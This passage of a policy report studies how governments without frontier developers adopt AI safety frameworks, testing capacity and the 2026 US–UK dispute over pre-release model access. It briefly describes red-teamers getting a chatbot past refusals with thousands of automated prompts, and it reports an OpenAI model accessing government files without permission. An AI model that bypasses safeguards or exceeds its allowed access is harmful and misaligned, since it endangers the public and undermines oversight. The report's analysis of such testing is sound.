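To use a framework from abroad, a host government must understand it, adapt it to local law and languages, test models or check what developers claim about them, and act on the results. These tasks need different people and powers, so a government may do one well and another hardly at all.

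| Task | Staff | Money | Access | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A few officials who know how AI testing works | Low | Published frameworks, and developers willing to answer questions | None |
| Adapting | Lawyers, linguists and specialists in fields such as health | Moderate, and recurring | Local data and test questions | Authority to issue guidance |
| Testing or checking | Engineers, and experts in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity | High | The model, ideally before release, or the developer's evidence | An agreement with the developer, or a right to demand access |
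| Acting | Investigators, lawyers and purchasing officers | Moderate, unless a case goes to court | Findings and incident reports that officials can use openly | Power to refuse a purchase, order changes, restrict a model or impose fines |

To understand a framework, officials must be able to question the evidence companies report as well as read the framework itself. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. An official who wants to rely on that figure has to ask which requests the testers used, how hard they tried to get around the safeguards, and whether they tested the version that local banks will buy. A government needs only a few people who can ask such questions, but AI companies want to hire them too.

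A host government must keep adapting a framework because laws and models keep changing. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) point out that funding must continue after a government announces its strategy, and that regulators with overlapping responsibilities need a workable way to coordinate. A ministry that pays consultants once to translate a framework may have nobody to revise it a year later.

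Testing usually costs the most. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused to answer direct questions, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. Work like this takes engineers, computing power and someone who knows whether the recipe would work. The institute pays staff below senior level up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Checking a developer's claims is cheaper because a government can ask for the evidence and repeat only part of the work.

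A government can act simply by refusing to buy a model. Under Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline, ministries verify a generative AI system before release and again after a major model update. To order a developer to change a model that the public uses, a government needs a law and probably lawyers who can defend the order in court. Britain's institute has no regulatory power. It tells companies about the weaknesses it finds and relies on them to fix the problems.

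### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on which of these tasks governments have assigned. Their August 2026 study covers 20 jurisdictions. Five are in Europe (the EU itself, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru) and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The other eight are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The team chose places where no locally headquartered developer had trained a frontier model, using a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. France and Canada qualify because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below that threshold. The United Kingdom's inclusion is debatable because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, although its parent company is American.

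The researchers chose jurisdictions to cover a range of regions and levels of influence, and languages the team could mostly read, so the sample isn't random. As a check, they scored each jurisdiction on its economy, defence, computing resources, diplomacy, institutions and participation in international AI governance. The scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no large gaps between them.

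Five researchers searched official gazettes, databases of laws and ministries' guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They ignored news reports and summaries. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it responded to a risk specific to such systems. They found 101 documents and checked them for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks; evaluating models or verifying claims about them; prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. An evaluation provision counted only if it directed an identified party to measure or check something and specified what. A duty to conduct an annual audit didn't count if the text left out what the auditor should examine.

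The team also recorded absences. A researcher could mark a jurisdiction as having nothing in an area only after searching every type of source and showing the results to an outside expert who knew of no further document. If the search was incomplete, the entry was "coverage uncertain". The finished dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The absences are among the most useful parts of the study because most trackers of AI policy don't show whether a country has no rule or nobody has checked.

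South Africa had no provisions in any of the four areas, having withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in every area, counting the EU law that applies in France and Germany. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Britain had 12 binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none of them imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

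The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation in 16 jurisdictions, but only six were binding. Ninety let organisations assess themselves, and only 30 provided for an independent third party, sometimes as an alternative. Most specified a type of test but not what would count as passing. Only two called for tests of human uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on that uplift.

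South Korea is probably best treated as a partial exception to the study's conclusion that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Schwab and colleagues also list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. South Korea's rules for the most advanced models are also narrower than the EU's. A Korean decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and adds conditions on how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall into the EU's class of most advanced models but not South Korea's.

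### Old institutions with new work

The study lists 144 public bodies with some responsibility for general-purpose AI. Nearly four in five had mandates that predate the technology. Of these, 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI without one. Governments created the other 31 specifically for AI. Only four of those 31 have enforcement powers, and one of the four is a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

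An existing mandate can help a regulator oversee AI. A bank supervisor already knows the firms it oversees, inspects them regularly and can threaten their licences. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates used this position to tell financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Its guidance isn't law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Brazil's National Council of Justice similarly requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and can order corrections.

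An existing regulator's mandate limits what it looks for. If a duty to report depends on a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment, an AI system can do serious harm without triggering it. A bank supervisor also has no authority over a developer that merely sells a model to a bank's customers.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others would have to persuade a regulator, a ministry or the developer to act. Persuasion may work well in a small government where officials know one another, but outside the EU, no law in the sample requires anyone to respond to these bodies' findings.

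### What legal texts leave out

A study of documents can show what a government has told people to do, but not whether they do it, so it can overstate or understate the government's influence. A count of binding laws, for example, would miss the influence of nonbinding guidance in Japan and Chile. Japan had no binding provisions in the study, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

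The researchers recorded the legal powers of each body but not its staff, budget or technical skill, so two regulators with equally strong powers would look the same even if one had two employees and the other had two hundred. Like the EU, Kenya has provisions in all four areas, but Kenya's come from a strategy, a code of practice and a bill that has not passed.

The researchers' categories also favour Europe somewhat, because they are based partly on the EU's AI Act. The researchers excluded most voluntary commitments by companies, as well as defence and national security, where much of the evidence is secret. AI models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated text, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Mistakes may remain, though probably not enough to turn 22% into a majority. To learn what happens in practice, somebody would have to follow individual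 cases and ask officials what reports they received and what they did next.

### Fitting an American framework to local rules

The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It doesn't set thresholds at which a developer must stop, so it is much less demanding than a frontier safety framework. But several countries have matched it to their own rules, so it is a good example of what adaptation involves.

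Singapore already had its own testing framework, AI Verify. In October 2023 its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches parts of AI Verify to parts of NIST's framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. The first American requirement in the table (NIST 2023) is that an organisation has transparent and effective policies for managing AI risks. It corresponds to items under nine headings in AI Verify, including safety, fairness and human oversight. A company that has worked through those items can reuse its answers for an American customer. NIST (2025) includes a second table, which covers the risks of generative AI.

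Neither government had to give up its own framework or pass a law, so this form of adaptation was fairly easy. Singapore's other guidance is also non-binding. Schwab and colleagues list a governance framework for generative AI, guidelines on securing AI systems and a 2026 starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Together they cover methods such as red-teaming and checks for hidden instructions that hijack a model. The only firm commitment in this area is that the government itself will test frontier models.

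A voluntary approach of this kind still needs money and expertise. Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. A poorer country could quickly copy the documents, but it might have few people able to run the tests in them.

Japan and the United States began by comparing terms, which NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* dates to April 2024. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the concepts in the American framework with those in Japan's AI guidelines for business. Starting with terms makes sense, because a Japanese company filling in the Hiroshima questionnaire struggled with the phrase "unreasonable risk". South Korea's telecommunications technology association produced a table for its own guidebook in December 2024.

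Canada is a harder case because an organisation may face federal rules and different rules in each province. The proposed federal AI law lapsed in January 2025, and in June 2026 the government confirmed that it would not introduce a successor. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026) keeps NIST's four functions and attaches Canadian requirements to them. For a high-impact system, these are outside review for the federal government, an accountability framework for Ontario, a fuller privacy assessment for Quebec and stronger accuracy checks for Alberta. An organisation works through one set of controls and uses it to produce the paperwork for each government.

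The Canadian version had 31 controls in June 2025 and 57 by July 2026, as governments changed their rules and new threats from AI agents appeared. Such a document needs continual updating. Etemad works for the company behind SCITUS. The paper demonstrates SCITUS on invented scenarios, so it shows that the rules can fit together but not that organisations save time or run safer systems.

All these crosswalks compare texts, so they will match an American and a Singaporean requirement for a testing policy even if nobody follows either. Crosswalks would also be harder to make for a frontier framework, because officials would have to decide whether two dangerous abilities, measured by different tests, are equally dangerous.

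### The network of AI institutes

Ten governments have a forum for working on such measurements together. The institutes of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names.

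The members' resources differ enormously. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* collected budgets in late 2024, and The Star has newer figures for Britain and the United States.

| Member | Reported funding | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £360 million | Government backing, as reported in May 2026 |
| United States | About $10 million | 2026 |
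| Canada | C$50 million | Funding reported in 2024 |
| EU | €46.5 million | Setting up the AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act |
| Singapore | $50 million | A grant starting in October 2022 |

These amounts cover different periods and duties, so they can't be ranked. Still, Britain's institute has about 100 employees, while Kenya does not appear to have published a budget for an institute. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* gives a large figure, but it covers the country's whole AI plan. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. This money might pay for some good tests, but the funders could stop or choose different subjects.

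KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that Kenya was the only African member at the first meeting of the international AI safety network, where its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it. Schwab and colleagues did not find a Kenyan evaluation body, although they recorded only bodies that appeared in the documents they studied. Membership gives Kenya contact with skilled testers, but it is weak evidence that Kenya can test a model itself.

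In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The evaluator first decides why the test is needed and exactly what ability it should measure, then chooses a suitable set of questions. If the best models all score nearly full marks, the test can't distinguish between them, and if the questions were in a model's training data, its score will be too high.

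The evaluator then has to find out what the model can really do. A prompt that suits one model may make another look incompetent, so the guidance recommends trying different prompts and recording every change. It also recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a sample of answers. This guidance could help a new institute avoid mistakes others have already made.

But the guidance leaves out most of what a frontier safety framework depends on. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of human uplift, or assessments that need a subject expert. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a government could follow every step, obtain a reliable score of 70% on a set of biology questions, and still not know whether to let hospitals use the model. The network plans to work on agent testing next.

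### Institutions that only look right

An institute can have a director, a website and a seat in an international network without ever testing a model. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) call this isomorphic mimicry in *Looking Like a State*. A government copies the outward form of an organisation that works elsewhere, and the form hides that its own version doesn't work. They developed the idea to explain why governments in poor countries gained so little ability to carry out their policies despite many years of development work with donors.

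Both sides can benefit from the pretence. Devpolicy Blog's *Confronting capability traps* quotes the argument that development agencies prefer to measure money spent and reforms adopted. A new organisation chart is easy to report as a success, but it may take years to learn whether the organisation does its job. A country that opens an AI institute may likewise gain invitations, grants and approval before the institute has examined anything. Researchers have made similar observations about bank regulators in poorer countries.

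Pritchett and colleagues also describe premature load bearing, in which people expect too much of a new system too soon. The Kenyan and Nigerian AI bills could create this problem. Both would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. If the country has few qualified auditors, the regulator may have to choose between approving weak ones and approving none, and either choice could discredit an otherwise sensible law. A regulator that started with one type of AI system, such as credit scoring, would have a better chance to learn.

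An institute that lacks legal powers can still do its job, so that lack alone doesn't make it mimicry. Britain designed its institute to test models and advise, and it does both. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and the companies have used the results to strengthen their systems. A copy without the skilled staff or the access to models would have the same legal weakness without being useful. China's AI safety association comes closer to mimicry, but some of its members do test models.

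The best way to tell a working institute from an imitation is to look for a decision it changed, such as a cancelled purchase or a repaired safeguard. This can be difficult for outsiders because institutes keep some findings secret. It is also too early to judge new institutes such as Australia's, which opened in 2026.

### Can small states share the work?

A small state may not need its own testers. A model that tells a user in London how to make anthrax will presumably tell a user in Nairobi too, so ten governments gain little by each testing for this separately. To use invented figures, if a thorough test of a model costs £3 million and checking it against local languages and uses costs each country another £300,000, ten countries working alone would spend £33 million. If they shared the main test, they would spend £6 million.

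In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue that no government has the capacity to deal with AI alone. They prefer many overlapping networks to one global authority, partly because if one network fails, the others can continue, and they want AI institutes to recognise each other's work. Members of the institutes' network have already tried joint testing. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

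The case for sharing is strongest for severe risks that come from the model itself. Sharing also helps officials learn, since they can use a common guide or ask a colleague abroad. But a country that relies on another's test has to know enough about it to trust the result. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. This precaution is reasonable, but it leaves countries that don't receive those details with a conclusion they can't check. Britain's institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

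Larger partners also choose what to test. NIST (2026) says the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Those interests overlap with Kenya's on biological weapons, but American officials have little reason to pay for tests in Kikuyu. Singapore's institute recommends testing a whole system in realistic conditions as well as the model inside it, and a foreign laboratory can't easily reproduce the conditions in a rural clinic.

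A country can even rely in part on a foreign regulator's powers. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by Iradukunda in which a government outside Europe would keep a database of serious AI incidents, using the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice, and share it with the EU's AI Office. The office could then use its own powers over the developer. If the developer fixed the model everywhere, the country that shared the data would benefit despite having no power over the developer itself.

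This would be cheap, but Iradukunda also warns that the office has too few resources for its job and that the stronger partner in such an arrangement sets the agenda. A European order to withdraw a model also would not remove it from the Kenyan market. Someone in Kenya would have to do that, or at least stop public bodies from buying it.

Pooling reduces the capacity a small state needs, mainly by sparing it the most expensive tests. The state would still need a few specialists who can judge other people's results, a way to test local uses, and an authority with power over local buyers or sellers. It could follow the French institute's advice on working with few resources, which is to decide first what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then begin with a light test and go further only if it finds something.

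A government that relies on a richer country to test AI models also relies on that country's access to them. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Other governments could read them only because an American company had given the institute access, and that access has since proved less secure than it looked.

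## When the home government controls access

In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to an important new model before its release, although it had money, skilled testers and a government that wanted the work done. The United States, the developer's home government, had reportedly asked for its own agencies to go first. The dispute soon ended, but it is the clearest test so far of whether a host country needs more than demand and capacity.

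### Testing by invitation

The AI Security Institute has never had a legal right to examine a model. When asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, ministers replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Developers still cooperated with the institute. Google DeepMind let it test Gemini 3 before release. In May 2026, a minister told the House of Commons that the institute was one of the few labs to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*.

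The British government also used what the institute learned from testing Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. In the *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers warned companies that the model was substantially better at cyberattacks than any the institute had assessed before. They added that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

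This arrangement depended on the developers' goodwill and, less visibly, on the American government not objecting. According to the AI Security Institute, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. But the American institute made that agreement under an earlier administration, and it did not prevent what happened in September.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

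Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not have access.

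De Zoete told the committee that the institute still saw some of the world's most capable models early, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued, in a passage quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, that the institute could test a range of models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". This argument is fair for capabilities, since testing one leading model gives some warning about its rivals. It is weaker for safeguards, because each company builds its own, and testing OpenAI's refusals reveals very little about Anthropic's.

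On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and another person who knew about the request, and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House didn't reply.

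The number of models the request affected is uncertain. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute may have missed those models too, but Mythos 5.1 is the only one it has been confirmed on the record to have missed. Even in that case, the cause is an inference, because Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request.

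The senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who hasn't fixed them, and each additional organisation that holds the model adds some risk of a leak. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and a delay in British testing leaves them less time to prepare.

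The official added that American review had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the developers were American companies. The institute's test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't necessarily contradict this. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was reviewing Astra too, so the Americans may have had it first. If so, the dispute was about who tests first, which can determine whether the second tester can test a model before release at all. If American agencies keep a model for 30 days and the developer releases it on the 31st, the British testers have at most a day with it before release.

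British officials publicly played down the effect, and a government statement said the institute was still working closely with the United States and both companies. It also said the risks "do not stop at national borders". The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

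The US then gave way, and developers could again share unreleased models with the institute, according to a Telegraph report dated 11 October and carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about the report. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, spoke publicly the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Narayan has therefore confirmed the outcome on the record, but the request that started the dispute is known only through unnamed officials.

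*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the length of the interruption as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

Any gap in access matters to a testing body because its tests go out of date quickly, and testers who miss a generation of models may spend months building a test that is already too easy. On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building. Both models breached it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the institute now plans to test other companies' models.

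### The June order against Anthropic

Three months before the dispute over testing, the US government had gone beyond making requests. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, the rules on what may be supplied to foreigners, against two Anthropic models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that he told the company by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Fable 5, the version for general use, had been on sale for three days.

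Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). In a statement quoted by The National (2026), Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of this kind that had led to harm.

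A group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

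A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's institute had tested both models before their launch. The testing did not protect British customers from losing access to the models. In the same debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards, some of which could reveal how to make dangerous substances. The member said that Anthropic had released the model anyway, and called for the institute to have the power to delay or stop a launch. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle such risks, and declined to discuss American export decisions.

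The June order helps explain Anthropic's behaviour in September. According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which retells Politico's report, the companies had to choose between withholding their models from the institute and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had just seen how damaging that displeasure could be. It was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in March. RUSI had argued in June that a company in this position had little leverage to refuse a request, even a voluntary one.

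### Washington's own voluntary arrangements

The US government was building its own voluntary arrangements during the same months. Foreign governments have no formal role in them, but may benefit if testing leads a developer to fix a model it sells everywhere.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What developers are asked to do | Likely gain for a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Give a US testing centre access to models before release | Any repairs to the model |
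| Executive order, June | Let the US government preview certain models before other partners | None directly, and a later turn to test |
| Testing framework, August | Accept tests of hacking ability, with access for up to 30 days | Any repairs to the model |
| Joint Commitment, September | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and board oversight | Safer models, if companies comply |

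In the May agreements, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British institute, test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, but had no permanent basis in law. The centre also has only about an eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), so skill and money evidently did not decide which government got access first.

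The executive order of 2 June made the American priority explicit by planning a voluntary preview of "covered models" for the US government before any other trusted partner. The threshold for covered models is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand access are set out in a published law.

The August framework followed from that order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that White House officials finished it on time and were then discussing the next steps. Axios reported in September that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework. Without the text, an ally that wants to test the same model doesn't know when the American review starts or what would end it, so it can't easily plan around the review.

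Government requests to limit a model's release can be hard to refuse, even for a company on good terms with the administration. In late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

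On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It deals with how companies govern themselves. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

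The one-page text describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

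Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no announced means of enforcing it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the commitment names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits of very different quality. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which could later become law.

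Other countries would gain from the commitment if it worked. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission, which the first layer is meant to prevent. But the auditors report to the company's board, so Australia would have to ask the company what the auditors found or hope that the US government shared it.

### Are demand and capacity enough?

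Britain had demand, money and expertise but still could not test Mythos 5.1 before release, so even all three together don't guarantee that a host country can carry out the pre-release testing in a safety framework.

It is more useful to treat the consent of the developer and its home government as separate from a host country's capacity than as part of it. A government can decide to hire more testers, but its access to another country's unreleased model depends on that consent. Britain's capacity was incomplete in the sense that capacity also includes model access and legal powers, but this defends the claim mostly by definition.

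In the earlier model of a firm's decision, the need for this consent adds a possible loss. A developer may gain from British testing because the testers find faults and customers trust the result. But if its home government objects, it may lose contracts, goodwill or permission to export, and that risk can outweigh strong demand from abroad. This risk affects pre-release testing most, because the developer still controls every copy of the model. The American government has much less say over whether a British hospital reports an AI failure to a British regulator.

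A single case shows that demand and capacity can fail, but not how often they will. Nobody outside these governments and companies knows how many models were eligible for British testing in 2026, or how many the institute received on time. The British government says it gives no running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A quiet refusal, or a request that the White House considered and dropped, might never become public.

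The circumstances were also unusual, because AI agents had recently broken into outside systems and the White House had been in conflict with one of the two developers for months. Vetoes might become less frequent in a calmer period, or more frequent as models become more capable.

The reversal may show that a home government finds it hard to keep shutting out a close ally whose testers are useful to it. It may instead show that access now depends on political favour, which Britain could win back because it has a well-known institute and, as Narayan suggested, a summit with the King at which ministers could talk to technology executives. Most countries have neither, and they had no early access to lose, so a policy that excluded them would not have made the news. Narayan was cautious about the result, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed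 about the permanence of any outcome".

### Laws, markets and reciprocal testing

The most obvious response is to replace voluntary cooperation with a legal duty. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator with the power to compel developers to provide models for testing and to set conditions for the models' release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has warned that the British government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. It called safeguards based on voluntary promises "imperfect and fragile", as quoted in Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

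A law would help most against a developer that preferred not to cooperate, and less against a foreign government. If Britain required a test that Washington had forbidden, the developer could obey both by not selling the model in Britain. A duty tied to British sales might not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Becoming a regulator can also make developers less willing to cooperate. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, and the British institute has benefited from having no power to punish the companies that help it.

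Conditions on market access have a similar limit. A host government could refuse to buy any model that its institute had not tested, and could encourage banks and hospitals to do the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer earns $500 million a year in Britain and $10 billion elsewhere, all from one model. Losing the British market would cost it $500 million a year, while an 18-day worldwide shutdown like the one in June would cost it about $518 million. The developer might therefore accept the loss of a medium-sized market to avoid a serious dispute with its home government. If several countries set the same condition, the developer would have more revenue at risk and more reason to argue their case in Washington.

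Britain has started looking for such partners. In April 2026 its then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Burnham has since proposed an agreement for the G20, the group of the largest economies, at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four aims, one of which is to let independent experts assess how well companies manage risks. Trump has rejected international guardrails, so an agreement that includes the United States may have to be weak on independent assessment.

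Reciprocal testing would give the home government a reason to grant access. Britain has the larger institute, and it could offer the Americans its results, its staff and the tests it builds in return for seeing models at the same time. Few other host countries could offer as much. The two countries could also set a date by which the American agencies must hand a model over, which would let the Americans go first, as they have said they want to, and still leave Britain time to test before release. The 2024 agreement to share access shows that both sides once saw a benefit in this, but also that such a promise needs support from the White House as well as from the testing bodies.

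Some countries may try to depend less on American developers. Britain is putting £1.6 billion into its own AI industry, including £1.1 billion for hardware, partly in the hope of supplying something that others can't do without. Building a rival frontier model would be harder. A University of Surrey white paper from August 2026 called direct competition with the United States and China all but impossible because of the money, infrastructure and talent they have invested.

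A host government can always test open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. These tests are worth doing, but they can't replace early access to closed models, which would give a government several months to prepare before attackers could download an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities.

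## Which commitments on AI have lasted

A company can publish and follow a safety framework without any government's permission, but its home government can block outside testing. Companies' own promises are therefore a fairer test of whether voluntary commitments last. We have good evidence on which written commitments have lasted, patchy evidence on whether companies have followed them, and very little on whether any of them has reduced risk.

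### Publication by the Seoul signatories

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a framework for severe risks. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks that March and the same twelve in December. Three of these companies had a policy before the Seoul summit, and the other nine published their first in the ten months after it. The deadline probably hurried companies that were already willing to publish. Companies that missed it faced no penalty and were given no new date.

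| Home country | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | | | Mistral AI |
| China | | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

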